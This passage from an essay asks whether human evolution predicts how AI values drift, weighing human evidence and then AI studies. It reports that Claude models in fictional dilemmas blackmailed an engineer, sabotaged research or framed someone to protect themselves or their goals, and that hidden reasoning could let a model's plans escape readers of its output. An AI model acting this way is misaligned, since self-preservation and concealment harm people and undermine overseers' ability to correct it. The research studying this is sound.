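He refuses to say whether Ev would be pleased, because she is fictional and any of several goals could have led her to make the same humans. If people one day replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule, she might not mind, or she might be horrified. But real AI developers do have preferences, and they might hate the ways their AIs surprise them.

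Ev may not have thought hard enough. A designer who knew that people liked sugar and were good at inventing things might have foreseen ice cream. Byrnes hopes that developers will do better but doubts it, because such outcomes look obvious only afterwards and an advanced AI will have far more options than anyone can list.

A more serious problem for the comparison is that Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can test an AI before they release it, look inside it and correct it while it works. Byrnes agrees that close supervision would make a big difference, but he is less confident in testing beforehand. He has seen plenty of human behaviour and has direct access to one human mind, yet he still has very little idea what humanity will be like in the future.

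Byrnes also describes an opposing view, held by Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, that an AI's values should extend further than its abilities, because knowing what you want is usually easier than knowing how to get it. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for example, but he is firmly against making one. An AI that had learned people's preferences could therefore apply them to things nobody can do yet. Byrnes replies that this works only if the AI's motive to respect those preferences is robust enough to survive new ideas and options.

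The drives covered here would surprise Ev to different degrees. She would recognise a father up at four in the morning with a feverish child, but she would be puzzled by a man who injects himself every week to make food less enjoyable.

### Matching the evidence to the claims

People who argue about drift may be predicting that human wants will stop serving human genes, that people will stop wanting what they used to want, or that their behaviour will change beyond recognition. The human evidence bears on these predictions differently:

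| Evidence | Wants stop serving genes | Old wants disappear | Behaviour becomes unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small families in rich countries | Strongly supports | Weakens, since most people still want children | Supports for family size |
| Parents' time and money, and the end of the kibbutz children's houses | Little bearing | Strongly weakens | Weakens |
| Adoption and pets | Supports | Weakens | Weakens |
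| Processed food and appetite drugs | Weakly supports, since much of the harm comes after people have had children | Weakens, though the drugs may change this | Partly supports |
| The decline of revenge killing in Europe | Little bearing | Supports for revenge, but not for the desire for respect | Partly supports |
| Eight billion people | Weakens only the idea that genetic success falls to zero | No bearing | No bearing |

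All of this is compatible with Sotala's weak claim, which is only that behaviour may diverge by some unknown amount. The weak claim is limited because it would also fit a species whose behaviour had hardly changed. The strong claim is easier to prove wrong, and it fits the evidence best on family size and poorly on how parents treat the children they have.

### Direct evidence from AI

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that we no longer need to rely on this comparison. If all you know is that most wars kill fewer than a million people, it is reasonable to expect the same of the next war. It would be absurd to estimate casualties that way for a war already under way, when there are reports from the battlefield. In 2005, it may have been sensible to base a guess about how AI would turn out partly on human evolution. Today researchers can train an AI and see how it behaves in situations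 it wasn't trained for.

Natural selection also differs from AI training. It shapes a genome, from which a brain must then grow and learn, and it selects only for reproduction. AI training adjusts the network itself and can correct it on every answer.

One reader of the post replied that the underlying worry doesn't depend on evolution. When a system scores well in training, we can't tell from the score how it succeeded, and without further study we can't be sure how it will behave outside training. That is right, but it is also a reason to study such systems further.

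In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic put versions of its Claude models into fictional dilemmas in which the AI could protect itself or its goals by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind 22% of the time. Training it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

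The researchers then trained the model on conversations much less like the test, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This cut the misbehaviour rate to about zero, with less than a twentieth as much text as the largest set of test-like examples. The model also did better on a separate, broader audit. Training on test-like examples improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

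In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later training by trial and error. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why these methods work. They tested the methods mainly on small and medium-sized models, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test.

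*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey's team, also at Anthropic, studies what happens inside AI models and finds that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Poor generalisation may also be getting harder to spot, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only what a model writes could miss what it is planning.

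These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues looked for training that would carry over and found some, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Together they fit the weak claim better than the strong one, because how far an AI's behaviour diverges seems to depend heavily on how people train it. But the situations in these tests differ from training much less than a modern city differs from a forager camp. In all of them, people could still switch the AI off, whereas leogao worries about what an AI would do once they couldn't.
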